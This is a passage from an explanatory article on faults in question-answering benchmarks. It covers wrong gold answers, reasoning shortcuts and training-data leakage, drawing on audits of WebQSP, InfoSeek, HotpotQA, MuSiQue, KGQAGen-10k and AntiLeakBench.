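Zhang and colleagues used the same protocol on 300 items from their own dataset, KGQAGen-10k, and judged 289 correct, or 96.3%. Allowing for sampling error, the range is about 94% to 98%. The annotators may have been more lenient because the team was checking its own work, but leniency is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

The age of the datasets explains some of the difference. KGQAGen-10k uses a copy of Wikidata from April 2025 and the team checked it the same year, so few answers had time to go out of date. WebQSP was already nine years old by then. A fair comparison would audit KGQAGen-10k again after several years, both as published and after rerunning its queries.

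Of the 11 faulty items, two contain their own answer, two inherit an error from Wikidata, and seven have an incomplete answer or are based on a false relation. In one of the seven, the question is who the architect of Costa Rica's national stadium was, and the gold answer is a politician who won several elections. In one of the two Wikidata cases, the gold answer is "Q9397141", the identifier of an entity without an English name.

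Another question is which owner of the Shroud of Turin is a dynastic house. The gold answers are the House of Savoy, two individuals and "pope". (The auditors made another mistake in the published error analysis by calling the House of Savoy an individual.) It is unclear how strict the automatic check was with such lists. According to the description of the method, the query's results and the model's answers must be identical, but according to the error analysis, they only need to overlap. If overlap was enough, an item could pass with answers missing or false ones added.

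Missing answers are also the fault reviewers are most likely to overlook, because someone who reads "Which mathematician…?" and sees a name that fits has no reason to search for a second. The 96.3% is therefore probably a little too high. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) uses a better procedure for questions with many answers. The researchers collected the original gold answers and every answer given by any tested system, then checked each by hand and sorted them into matches, non-matches and debatable cases. This finds a missing answer if at least one system gave it.

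### When the answers and the documents have different sources

InfoSeek is a set of questions about photographs. Its answers come from Wikidata triples, but models have to find them in Wikipedia articles. One question is about the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The gold answer is 10 feet, but the article about the memorial does not mention that figure.

Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, had a language model check whether the article about each pictured subject supports the gold answer. The model found no support for about 22% of the InfoSeek answers, compared with about 1% in E-VQA, a similar dataset whose builders chose the answers from the articles themselves. This contrast is good evidence that mixing sources causes most of the unsupported answers. Other InfoSeek answers contradict the article,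 sometimes only slightly, as with a McLaren sports car that weighs 1,302 kilograms according to one source and 1,301 according to the other.

Ambiguity affected even more questions, 47% in InfoSeek and 59% in E-VQA. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or width. Ma and colleagues blame question templates, which drop details from the original triple.

They then repaired both datasets with the help of language models and tested the same systems again. On the 1,924 InfoSeek questions they used for this, the repair had changed 76% of the questions and 39% of the answers:

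| System | Original InfoSeek | Repaired InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki-PRF | 44.9% | 43.6% |
| ReflectiVA | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| IBA | 34.5% | 42.4% |
| EchoSight | 30.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, without search | 21.4% | 28.3% |

IBA overtook ReflectiVA and came close to Wiki-PRF, so the faults had affected the ranking as well as the scores. But Ma and several of the same colleagues developed IBA, which gained the most. EchoSight and Qwen2.5-VL gained almost as much, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely, but an independent repair would be more convincing. Two of the researchers had also worked on the audit of the 16 datasets, so the two studies did not reach the same conclusion independently.

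Most of the improvement seems to come from clearer questions. When EchoSight had found the right article, its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1% on questions where the repair changed only the question. Where the repair changed only the answer, accuracy went from 44.2% to 44.3%, although there were just 70 such questions.

Some faults remained after the repair. Two doctoral students answered 200 of the repaired InfoSeek questions using the right passages, and their answers matched the gold answers 91.5% of the time on average. One of the problems remaining in the two datasets is a question about the year the Nuremberg Palace of Justice officially opened. The gold answer is 1916, but the passage gives only the construction dates, 1909 to 1916.

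### When language models dispute the gold answer

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, examined gold data for linking names to Wikipedia entries, a task builders face when they extract their own graph. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 extracted facts from documents that already had gold annotations, and a third model linked the names in these facts. About one link in six differed from the gold link. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed a sample of these conflicts and judged the gold link wrong in 65.0% of the cases for Qwen and 63.3% for GPT-4.1.

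The two-thirds figure applies only to links that were already in dispute, because the judges saw no others. If all the undisputed links are right, about 11% of the gold links overall are wrong.

No person checked the judges' decisions. The two judges agreed far more often than chance, and a third model, GPT-6 Astra, gave similar figures. But language models can share a bias, for example towards the best-known person with a given name, and agreement between them would not reveal it.

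The judges also looked at extracted facts that the benchmark counted as wrong. They found that the document supported 20.5% of these facts for Qwen and 15.8% for GPT-4.1, and that the annotators had left them out. Counting them as right would raise the share of correct facts from 42% to 54% for Qwen and from 31% to 42% for GPT-4.1.

Even with the higher figures, building a benchmark from an automatically extracted graph is risky. Some of the remaining errors are harmless, such as recording a place as a "location" where the gold data use a relation for administrative areas. Many others would put false triples into the graph, and any check that queries the graph would then confirm them.

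### What wrong answers do to scores

Suppose a share e of the gold answers is wrong and no system ever gives one of these wrong answers. If a system's accuracy under perfect marking would be a, and would be the same on questions with right and wrong gold answers, its observed accuracy is a(1 − e).

If every faulty item in WebQSP has a wrong gold answer, then e = 0.48 and a perfect system scores 52%. Systems with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 46.8% and 41.6%, so the better system still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.2. Because both systems answer the same questions, it takes about twice as many questions to show that the gap is real as it would if every gold answer were correct.

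Actual WebQSP scores don't fit this model. RoG, one of the retrieval systems that Cattaneo and colleagues retrained, scored about 86% in 2023 on a measure that accepts any answer from the gold list. A fuller formula is a(1 − e) + me, where m is the share of faulty items on which the system still gives the recorded answer. To reach 86% with e = 0.48, even a system that solves every sound item must give the recorded answer on at least 71% of the faulty ones.

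A value of m that high is plausible. RoG's developers trained it on WebQSP questions and let it search Freebase, so it could learn to give the same outdated answers as the dataset. A system can also be marked correct on a question with an incomplete answer list if it names a listed answer, or on an ambiguous question if it picks the same reading as the annotator. High scores on a faulty benchmark may therefore partly reflect how well a system has adapted to the faults.

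In other benchmarks, m can be close to zero. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies tests in which a model has to pick the right meaning of a word. When researchers corrected 211 gold answers, GPT-5.5 gained 190 points and lost 5, so it had rarely given the old, wrong answer. In contrast, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes an image benchmark where correcting the labels turned 26% of a model's errors into successes, but also turned 13% of its successes into errors, because those answers had matched wrong labels. The model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem with the labels.

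The assumption that faults are spread evenly can also be wrong. If faults are more common among hard questions, for instance because the builder removed every question a model could answer, they lower the scores of strong systems the most, because weak systems would have failed many of those questions anyway.

Finally, the order of systems can change if they differ in m. How much it changes varies between fields. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, about 95% of the pairs of models kept their order after the correction. But *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) finds only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after. That study is closer to the knowledge-graph case, because its systems translate questions into database queries and the gold answer comes from running a query. After the corrections, CHESS gained at least 26 correct answers and lost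 four, while SFT CodeS-15B gained at least nine and lost three.

### Correct answers that score zero

Exact-match scoring can mark correct answers wrong even when the gold answer is true and complete. QALD-9 records the Earth's diameter in metres as "1.2742e+07", without the unit, so a model that answers "12,742 km" scores zero.

To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues scored the KGQAGen-10k test questions by exact match and by semantic match, in which GPT-4o-mini rechecks the failed answers as it did in their oracle test. The scores are the average share of the recorded answers that a model named:

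| Model | Exact match | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o, with the supporting subgraph | 82.5% | 84.9% |

Exact match lowered GPT-4.1's score by almost 10 points. It also reversed the ranking of the two Llama models, although their scores are close under either rule.

The last row matters more for interpreting such results. With the supporting subgraph, GPT-4o scored only about 2 points lower under exact match than under semantic match, compared with 9 points lower without it. The subgraph usually contains the answer exactly as Wikidata spells it, so the model can copy the name. Supplying the subgraph therefore appears to add 37 points under exact match but 31 under semantic match, because part of the exact-match gain comes from matching Wikidata's spelling.

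Mistakes in semantic match, by contrast, can raise a score but never lower it, because GPT-4o-mini only sees answers that have already failed. Wikidata lists alternative names for many entities, and a program could accept those without asking a model. This would handle cases like "AUD" and "Australian dollar", but not differences in units or date precision.

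## Questions that can be answered without the intended reasoning

A question can have a true and complete answer and still fail to test the reasoning its builder intended. Suppose the intended solution has multiple steps, and each step after the first needs the result of an earlier one. A shortcut is any procedure that reaches the gold answer while skipping at least one of these steps.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple calculation to explain the danger of shortcuts. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all k steps of a question right with probability pᵏ. Suppose it can also guess the result of the last step correctly with probability r, without doing the others. If p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, doing all the steps works better on a two-step question (0.9² = 0.81), but guessing works better on a four-step question (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Shortcuts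 therefore help most on the longest questions, which are supposed to be the most demanding.

A shortcut is invalid if all the facts it relies on could be true while the gold answer is wrong. For example, the link from Gregory the Illuminator to "saint" gives the right answer about his grandchild only by coincidence. Skipping a step is sometimes valid, as with the direct link from Nieuw-Weerdinge to the Netherlands.

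### Kinds of shortcut

The simplest shortcut is an answer that appears in the question. For example, a model can answer the two-hop question "Which prize is named after the founder of the Nobel Prize?" by repeating the only prize in the question. Naming the answer does little harm when the question offers a choice, such as which of two writers was born first, because the model still has to find both birth dates to do better than chance.

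A question can also give more clues than it needs. Cattaneo and colleagues discuss the example "Which musical instrument is played by both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish?" Wikidata lists guitar, piano and voice for Geffen's child, but only guitar for Lickerish, so the second clue is enough. Answering from that clue alone is valid reasoning, but the item counts as a two-hop question with two seed entities when it takes only one fact to answer, so it makes models look better at combining facts than they are. Some clues add nothing. Dynamic-KGQA has a question about an American university alumnus with the same nationality as the creator of *Kryptos*, an American sculpture. Zhang and colleagues point out that any American alumnus qualifies.

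A direct link in the graph can bypass the hops, as in the cases of Gregory and Nieuw-Weerdinge. Whether such a link is harmful depends on what it means, so a builder can't judge this by counting hops.

In other items, only one candidate has the right type. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, give the example of a question about the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that it used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied is about an animal, so the reader can take the answer from it and ignore the reserve. This shortcut is invalid, since nothing in that paragraph connects the bonobo to the reserve. It also depends on which paragraphs are supplied, and wouldn't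 work if the reader had to search all of Wikipedia.

Finally, the wording, length or position of a passage can reveal the answer. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) describes a question that asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The context says that the Oberoi Group "is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi". That sentence shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without learning how the family and the company are related. Similarly, if the murderer in a set of mysteries usually had the longest chapter, a model could do well by comparing lengths. Such patterns are always harmful because they have nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

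### How many HotpotQA questions need two paragraphs

Much of the early evidence comes from HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset of about 113,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote the questions from Wikipedia rather than from a graph, but many have the same form as the Reynolds question. Each comes with the two paragraphs the reader should need and eight distractors, which are irrelevant paragraphs that share words with the question.

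Min and colleagues built a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it can't combine information across paragraphs. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and estimates how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. It then gives the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. Its F1 score was 67.1%, while the best system at the time reached 69.8% on a different set of test questions.

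People could do it too. On 200 questions where an entity links the two paragraphs, graduate students scored 87.4% with all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1% without the first of the two needed ones. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by hand:

- 27 really needed both paragraphs.
- 35 had weak distractors, usually because only one paragraph contained an answer of the right type.
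- 26 had redundant clues. One asks about the industrialist who founded Kaiser Ventures and became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
- 8 needed only one fact to begin with.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Better distractors could fix the 35 questions in the second group, but not the 34 in the next two, where the problem is the question itself. Shortcuts are also less common than a high score with a paragraph missing suggests. In this sorting, about 69% of the questions had a shortcut, yet people kept 94% of their score. They probably guessed right on some of the others, since there may be only two or three plausible answers.

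Fixing the distractors was hard. When Min and colleagues replaced them with the paragraphs their model rated most likely to contain the answer, its score fell to 46.8%, but retraining on questions with such distractors raised it to 60.1%. When they allowed only distractors about the same type of entity, the score fell to 40.7% and recovered to 58.4% after retraining. A drop in one model's score therefore doesn't prove that a shortcut is gone, because a retrained model may learn another.

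Chen and Durrett also studied WikiHop, which is closer to the graph-based benchmarks. Its questions consist of an entity and a relation, and the model picks the missing entity from a list. A model that saw only the question and the list, without any documents, got 59.7% right, compared with 56.0% for one published system that read the documents. In one example, the question is who employed Navarro, and only one of the candidates is an organisation.

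One study turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random entities from the documents as wrong options. A model without the documents scored 68.0%, and one with them scored 70.0%. Benchmark builders who offer a list of answers should therefore use wrong options of the same type as the right one, so that a model can't rule them out by type.

### How MuSiQue tries to enforce every step

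Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue to prevent these shortcuts. They took one-fact questions from five existing datasets and merged two of them only if both passed a test. For the Reynolds question, the tests would look like this:

1. Two trained models get "Where was Ryan Reynolds born?" without any documents. If they can answer it, the builders drop the pair, because a reader wouldn't need the first document.
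2. Two other models get the second question with the bridge entity hidden: "Who is the city of ____ named after?" They also get the paragraph about Vancouver and nine distractors. If they still pick George Vancouver, the builders drop the pair, because a reader wouldn't need to know where Reynolds was born.

About three-quarters of the first questions passed, but only 26.5% of the second ones did. The builders combined the surviving pairs into questions with up to four hops, which crowd workers wrote out in natural English. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including distractors that contain the answers to other one-fact questions in the collection, so a model can't recognise the distractors by their style. The builders split the data so that no one-fact question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set reappears in the test set.

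Trivedi and colleagues tested how much these measures matter by building versions of the dataset without them. A model that could use only one paragraph scored 32.0% on the normal version and 59.2% when they left out the tests on pairs. When they split the data at random instead, it scored 85.1%, and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5%. Benchmarks built from a graph risk the same problem, because the same triple can easily end up in both training and test questions. KGQAGen-10k, for example, has a random split.

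The table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a 2020 dataset that combines facts using a few handwritten rules. All figures are F1 scores, and the models were trained on 20,000 questions from each dataset.

| What the reader gets | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: only the question | 19.6% | 27.0% | 4.6% |
| Model: only the paragraphs | 18.4% | 50.1% | 3.4% |
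| Model: the question and one paragraph | 64.8% | 60.1% | 32.0% |
| People: everything | 84.5% | 83.2% | 78.0% |

MuSiQue is harder to answer through shortcuts, but it is also harder in general. Trivedi and colleagues estimated that one of their models could score 63.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 37.8% on MuSiQue without connecting one paragraph to another. The model normally scores 79.5% and 47.3%, so shortcuts could account for about 80% of its score on each benchmark. Still, a model that scores 75% on MuSiQue probably can't be relying on these shortcuts alone, since the estimated score from them is only 37.8%.

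Scores by number of hops also suggest that some models skip steps. One of the models in *MuSiQue* works through the chain explicitly, and its score falls from 57.9% on two-hop questions to 47.9% on three and 28.1% on four. A model that gets each step right 76% of the time would show roughly this pattern. Another model processes its whole input at once and scores about 42% regardless of the number of hops. If it carried out every step, its score should be lower on longer chains.

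The dataset also has a stricter version, in which every question appears twice, once with all the evidence and once without the paragraphs needed for one of the steps. A model gets credit only if it correctly identifies which version is answerable. The one-paragraph model's score drops from 35.7% to 2.3%, while the score of a model that selects several paragraphs drops from 52.3% to 34.8%. Part of the fall is due to the stricter scoring. The labels also seemed wrong in 5 of the 50 cases that one of the researchers checked by hand.

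### Shortcuts in newer graph-based datasets

Some newer datasets still have the old problem of questions that give away their answers. Cattaneo and colleagues found that 9.4% of the test questions in KGQAGen-10k, about 100 questions, contain their own answer. Zhang and colleagues counted only 2 such questions in their audit of 300 items, where that rate would give about 28. This is probably because they looked mainly for false or incomplete answers, and an answer that the question gives away can still be true.

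A related problem affects systems that search the graph. KGQAGen records the entity it started exploring from, and Zhang and colleagues let the systems they tested start there too. But in 70.8% of the test questions, this entity is one of the answers. If KGQAGen starts from the Nobel Prize and writes a question whose answer is the Nobel Prize, a system that also starts there has the answer before it searches. Scores for graph-search systems on this dataset are therefore hard to trust, though this problem doesn't affect scores for language models tested without the graph.

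One of the two safeguards in GTSQA, the dataset by Cattaneo and colleagues, is that every supporting subgraph must be a tree (connected, with no loops) in which every branch ends in a seed entity or the answer. The question about the prize named after the founder of the Nobel Prize would fail this requirement, because its path leads from the prize to Alfred Nobel and back to the prize. Cattaneo and colleagues report no circular questions in GTSQA.

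The other safeguard is a test for unnecessary clues. Let S be the set of seed entities and A(S) the set of answers that the full query returns. For a smaller set S′, the program keeps only the paths from the entities in S′ to the answer and runs that shorter query. The question is non-minimal if A(S′) = A(S) for some S′ that leaves out at least one seed entity. In the instrument example:

- A({Geffen, Lickerish}) = {guitar}
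- A({Geffen}) = {guitar, piano, voice}
- A({Lickerish}) = {guitar}

The last line equals the first, so the question is non-minimal.

The program tries every subset, up to 2ˢ − 1 queries for s seed entities, or 31 for five. A builder who only wants to know whether a question is minimal could run just s queries, each leaving out one seed entity. Leaving out a seed entity can add answers but never remove any, so if a small subset gives the original answers, every larger subset that contains it does too. The full search helps find the smallest sufficient set.

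By this test, 7,852 of the 30,477 training questions (26%) are non-minimal. They are still valid, so they stay in the dataset with a label, but the test set has none. One non-minimal question is about the director of the Italian film based on *The Vicomte of Bragelonne*, and leaving out "Italian" gives the same two directors.

The result depends on what Wikidata contains. If an editor added the lute to Lickerish's entry, his clue alone would give two instruments and the question would become minimal. Minimal questions can also be easy to guess. If one clue leaves three possible answers and the second rules out two of them, both clues are necessary, but a model that ignores the second and picks the most common answer will often be right.

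The test also has nothing to remove when a question has only one seed entity, as about a third of the questions in the test set do. Shortcuts like the link from Gregory to "saint" can therefore pass. Shortcuts in the names of entities can pass too. One three-hop question asks who wrote the lyrics of the national anthem of the country where the Nauru reed warbler lives. The first hop should lead from the bird to Nauru, but the bird's name already contains the country. A check of the graph can't detect this because it uses only the links between entities, not their names.

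### Testing for shortcuts by removing or changing the input

Builders can look for such problems by taking away something that the intended reasoning needs and checking whether the score collapses.

The simplest check is a closed-book test, in which a model answers without the documents or the graph. GPT-4o answered 90.4% of the FreebaseQA questions this way, and GPT-4.1 answered 34% of the GTSQA test questions. A high score shows that a model doesn't need the documents or the graph, but the model may still have done the reasoning by combining several facts it recalled from training.

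A tester can also remove one needed document at a time. If the model still answers correctly more often than in the closed-book test, the remaining documents must contain clues to the answer. Without that comparison, memory could explain the result. On MuSiQue, the score is 32.0% with one paragraph and 4.6% with only the question, so most of the 32.0% must come from the paragraph. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts that use both documents, such as picking the only name that appears in both.

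Removing the question shows whether the documents alone point to the answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model that never saw the question identified the needed paragraphs with an F1 score of 92%, probably because the distractors looked different from those paragraphs. When Trivedi and colleagues took MuSiQue's distractors from all of Wikipedia, the same kind of model scored 66.4% at finding the needed paragraphs, but it scored 0% with distractors from their own collection. This test misses shortcuts that involve the question, such as matching its words, but shortening the question can reveal some of them. Min and colleagues kept only five words, starting from the question word, and their one-paragraph model still scored 52.1%, compared with 67.1% for the full question.

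Another option is to shuffle the names. In a murder mystery, the tester can swap the two suspects' names throughout the story, which also changes the gold answer. A model that follows the evidence should change its answer, and one that keeps the old name is relying on something else, such as an association with the name. But a model that changes its answer could still be choosing the suspect with the longer chapter, since the swap doesn't change the chapter lengths or most of the wording.

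Simple rules can detect that kind of shortcut without a language model. Sprague and colleagues tried two on MuSR. Picking the suspect with the longest chapter solved 50.0% of the murder mysteries, the rate expected from guessing. In the stories about moving objects, picking the most frequently mentioned location was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 24.6% for guessing.

The second result is 11 percentage points above chance, although Sprague and colleagues describe both as near chance. With 256 questions, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck if the questions are independent. GPT-4, given the same instructions as the other models, scored 60.9%, well above the word-counting rule. But four of the smaller models scored between 29% and 34%, which is slightly better than guessing but worse than that rule, so their results are not evidence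 that they can follow the stories. When a rule fails, as the one about chapter length did, it shows only that that pattern doesn't help.

### Whether passing the tests shows that a model used the intended steps

Even when these tests find no shortcut, one may exist. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated their filter on the finished MuSiQue validation questions with models trained on the final dataset, 21% of the second questions failed. Those questions had passed the original filter, so the new models must have found cues the earlier ones missed. A much stronger model from 2026 could presumably find more.

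A model may answer even a sound question without the intended reasoning. *Omanic*, a dataset of 967 expert-reviewed four-hop questions, includes the answer to each hop, so a model's intermediate answers can be checked too. If a model gets the final answer right and an intermediate one wrong, it probably took a shortcut. But a model that gets all four hops right when asked about each may still have reached the final answer another way. *Omanic* (2026) also reports that errors carry over along the chain and that later hops have higher error rates.

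Models can also store shortcuts internally. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes neurons that link the first entity in a chain directly to the last. It reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three without such shortcuts. A test that changes only the documents might not reveal these shortcuts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to observe directly how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal features that represent Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step. But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model was using the intended reasoning and a shortcut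 at the same time, so there may be no clear answer to which of the two produced "Austin".

Most benchmark builders can't look inside the models they test, but they can make a similar change in the documents. For the Reynolds question, a builder could change his birthplace to Victoria and include a document about that city. The correct answer then becomes Queen Victoria. With a graph, the builder only has to change one triple, rerun the query and rewrite the documents that mention the birthplace. If a model still answers "George Vancouver", it didn't use the new birthplace. If it answers "Queen Victoria", it can't have relied on a remembered link between Reynolds and George Vancouver, though it could still have used a cue in the new text.

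## Overlap with training data

Leakage can take three forms, which researchers often lump together as "contamination":

- Item leakage: the training data contained the question with its gold answer, for instance because someone had posted the benchmark online. The model can then give the gold answer without connecting any facts.
- Fact leakage: the training data contained the facts but not the question. The model can still answer by combining the facts from memory.
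- Text leakage: the training data contained the documents that the builder supplies as evidence, such as Wikipedia's article on Vancouver.

A question generated from Wikidata today can't be in the training data of an existing model, which rules out item leakage for now. But the facts behind the question are usually old. Most of the facts in GTSQA, for example, were already in the 2015 extract that Cattaneo and colleagues started from, so they had been public for about ten years. Attaching Wikipedia articles as context adds text leakage. Model-written documents avoid text leakage but still contain the same old facts.

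Protection against item leakage also ends when the builder publishes the questions, since later models may train on them. Cattaneo and colleagues think recent models have probably trained on the older datasets based on Freebase.

The harm from overlap depends on what the benchmark tests. If it tests what a model knows, only item leakage spoils it, because the model is supposed to have learned the facts in training. If it tests searching or reading, fact leakage does as much damage, because the model can answer without reading the documents. Text leakage alone is less harmful, because a model that saw an article in training but didn't retain the relevant fact still has to read it.

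### What models can answer without documents

GPT-4o scores 90.4% on FreebaseQA closed-book, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the questions are too easy. Many of the facts are well known, but the trivia questions are older than the dataset, so GPT-4o may also have seen some of them with their answers in training. The score alone can't show which explanation is right.

Multi-hop questions are harder to answer from memory, but newer models get many of them right. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) tests Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with no documents and with HippoRAG 2, a search system that combines a graph with text. These are the F1 scores:

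| Benchmark | No documents | With HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.3% | 75.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 42.8% | 71.0% |
| MuSiQue | 26.1% | 48.6% |
| LV-Eval | 6.0% | 12.9% |

In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues' question-only model had scored 4.6% on MuSiQue. Gu and colleagues cite the 26% as an example of how such benchmarks age.

LV-Eval replaces key words and phrases to limit leakage, and its closed-book score is much lower than MuSiQue's, but its score with search is also low. The closed-book score is 47% of the score with search on LV-Eval and 54% on MuSiQue, so much of the difference between the two benchmarks seems to come from LV-Eval being harder. LV-Eval also has only 124 questions in this test.

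None of these scores proves item leakage. On one-fact questions, Llama 3.3 70B scores 54.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, and 32.5% on PopQA, which asks about less common entities. If it answers multi-hop questions by recalling each fact independently with probability p, it would answer about 30% of two-hop questions and 17% of three-hop questions at p = 0.55, but only 11% of two-hop questions at p = 0.33. A score of 26% is towards the top of this range, so fact leakage could explain most of it, but some item leakage is possible.

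A model can answer a question correctly without the source text even when that text wasn't in its training data. The case files in RECON are invented, so no model had been trained on them. Moharir and colleagues gave three models all 1,604 questions without the files and told them to abstain if they weren't confident. On 190 questions (12%), at least two of the three still gave the right answer. They must have inferred it from the question or from general knowledge of how such cases go.

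Rewording questions can help identify item leakage, since a model that has memorised a question may depend on its phrasing. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests this on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. Six models answered questions in their original form, paraphrased, and with indirect references in place of direct ones. Most did worse as the wording moved away from the original. In law and ethics, scores fell by an average of 20 percentage points from the original to the indirect version. Indirect references also make a question harder to understand, which probably explains some of the drop.

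### AntiLeakBench: asking only about what has changed

The obvious way to avoid fact leakage is to ask about facts that are newer than the model. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, automate this with Wikidata, which records start and end dates for many facts. Their program works in four steps:

1. It collects dated facts, groups them by subject and relation, and sorts each group by start date. One group lists the football teams of Lionel Messi.
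2. It keeps a fact if the object changed after the model's training cutoff. Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023, so his new team qualifies for a model with an earlier cutoff. A player who left and then returned to the original team doesn't count.
3. It searches the history of the relevant Wikipedia article for a version saved after the change. It accepts the article if the summary names both the subject and the new object.
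4. It fills a template, such as "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?", and records the new object and its alternative names as the gold answer.

For a multi-hop question, the program starts from the changed fact and follows further links. In one example, the question is who coaches Messi's team, and the context is the articles on Messi and on the coach, Gerardo Martino. The program can make any item harder by adding three, five or seven articles from other items.

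There is also a multiple-choice version with four options. For single-hop questions, the options are the right answer, the outdated answer, an unrelated answer and "Unknown". People choose the relations and write the templates, and the program does the rest.

Three graduate students checked 100 single-hop and 100 multi-hop items. On average, they judged 96.7% of the single-hop answers and 97.3% of the multi-hop answers correct, and found the context sufficient in 97.3% and 98.7% of cases. These figures are very good for a benchmark that takes answers from Wikidata and documents from Wikipedia, a mix that caused many unsupported answers in InfoSeek. The requirement that the summary name both entities probably helps. However, the students didn't check the main claim, which is that the facts are new to models.

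### What happens after the cutoff

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on facts from before and after their cutoffs. They used changes from 2022 for the five older models and changes from May 2023 to August 2024 for the rest. On single-hop questions where the models were given only the correct article, most did worse on facts from after their cutoffs. The performance of Vicuna 7B, an open model with a cutoff of September 2022, began to decline for facts from around that date. GPT-4o-mini's performance was steady for facts up to its October 2023 cutoff and declined for later ones.

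The multiple-choice results help explain why. Over the period, the share of correct answers from Mistral Nemo, another open model, fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory inflates scores on older facts. But outdated answers account for the whole decline, which suggests a second effect. After Messi's move, a model that still associates him with Paris has a memory that contradicts the article, so its score depends partly on whether it answers from the article or from memory. Questions about people absent from the model's training data would separate this effect from reading ability.

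Some models' performance also declined before their cutoffs. Wu and colleagues suggest that training data contain less about the most recent events because people take time to write about them. That is plausible, but the later questions might also be harder. If so, the performance of models with much later cutoffs should decline over the same months.

GPT-4o had the highest average score across all the written-answer tests, at 77.2% exact match and 87.9% F1. On single-hop questions, adding seven irrelevant articles cut Mistral 7B's exact-match score from 65.4% to 7.3%, while GPT-4o's rose from 81.2% to 84.8%. The overall averages include facts from before the training cutoff. About half of the 15 months covered came before GPT-4o's cutoff, so its 77.2% reflects both old and new facts.

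### Is AntiLeakBench strictly free of contamination?

Wu and colleagues describe their items as "strictly contamination-free", but there are several reasons to doubt "strictly". They could have checked the claim directly with a closed-book test, in which models answer without the documents, but they gave the models the documents in every test.

News often gets out before a fact becomes true. Wikidata's start date for Messi at Inter Miami is July 2023, when he joined, but he had announced the move in early June. A model with a cutoff at the end of June could already know his next team. Election results are less certain in advance, but a model can often guess them from earlier coverage. Alexander Stubb, for example, was among the favourites well before he won Finland's presidency in February 2024.

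In a multi-hop question, only the first fact has to be new. In one published item, the model must name the spouse of the President of Finland. Stubb's election was recent, but he had been married for years, so a model that finds his name in the first article can recall his wife's name without using the second. In another item, the model must give the citizenship of the head coach of an American football player's team. It can guess the answer, the United States, without identifying the team, because nearly all coaches in that league are American.

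The documents are not entirely new either. Wu and colleagues say that the revised articles can't be in the training data because they date from after the cutoff. This applies only to the parts that changed, and most of Messi's article was the same before his move.

The method also requires knowing the cutoff, which some companies don't disclose. Wu and colleagues had to estimate it for three of the 12 models, and for two of those they give only a year. The cutoff hardly matters if a model can search the web for the new fact, so the tester would have to turn search off.

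Each release is useful only for a short time. The newest facts in the tested version date from August 2024, so a model trained on data from 2026 may have seen all of them, perhaps along with the published questions. Rebuilding the benchmark takes little work, but scores from different releases aren't comparable because the questions differ. To compare an old model with a new one, a tester would have to run both on questions about facts newer than either model's training data.

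Even so, the approach greatly reduces leakage for single-hop questions if the tester knows the model's training cutoff and leaves a margin of several months after it.

### HybridRAG-Bench: questions from recent papers

A benchmark builder can also look for new documents instead of changed facts. HybridRAG-Bench, from *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), takes its material from recent papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work.

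They motivate it with an experiment on questions about films and sports from March 2024. Three models from the Chinese company Alibaba answered from memory:

| Model | Training cutoff | Films | Sports | Sports, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | June 2023 | 24.4% | 16.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | October 2023 | 34.3% | 23.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | mid-2024 | 43.9% | 32.7% | 27.4% |

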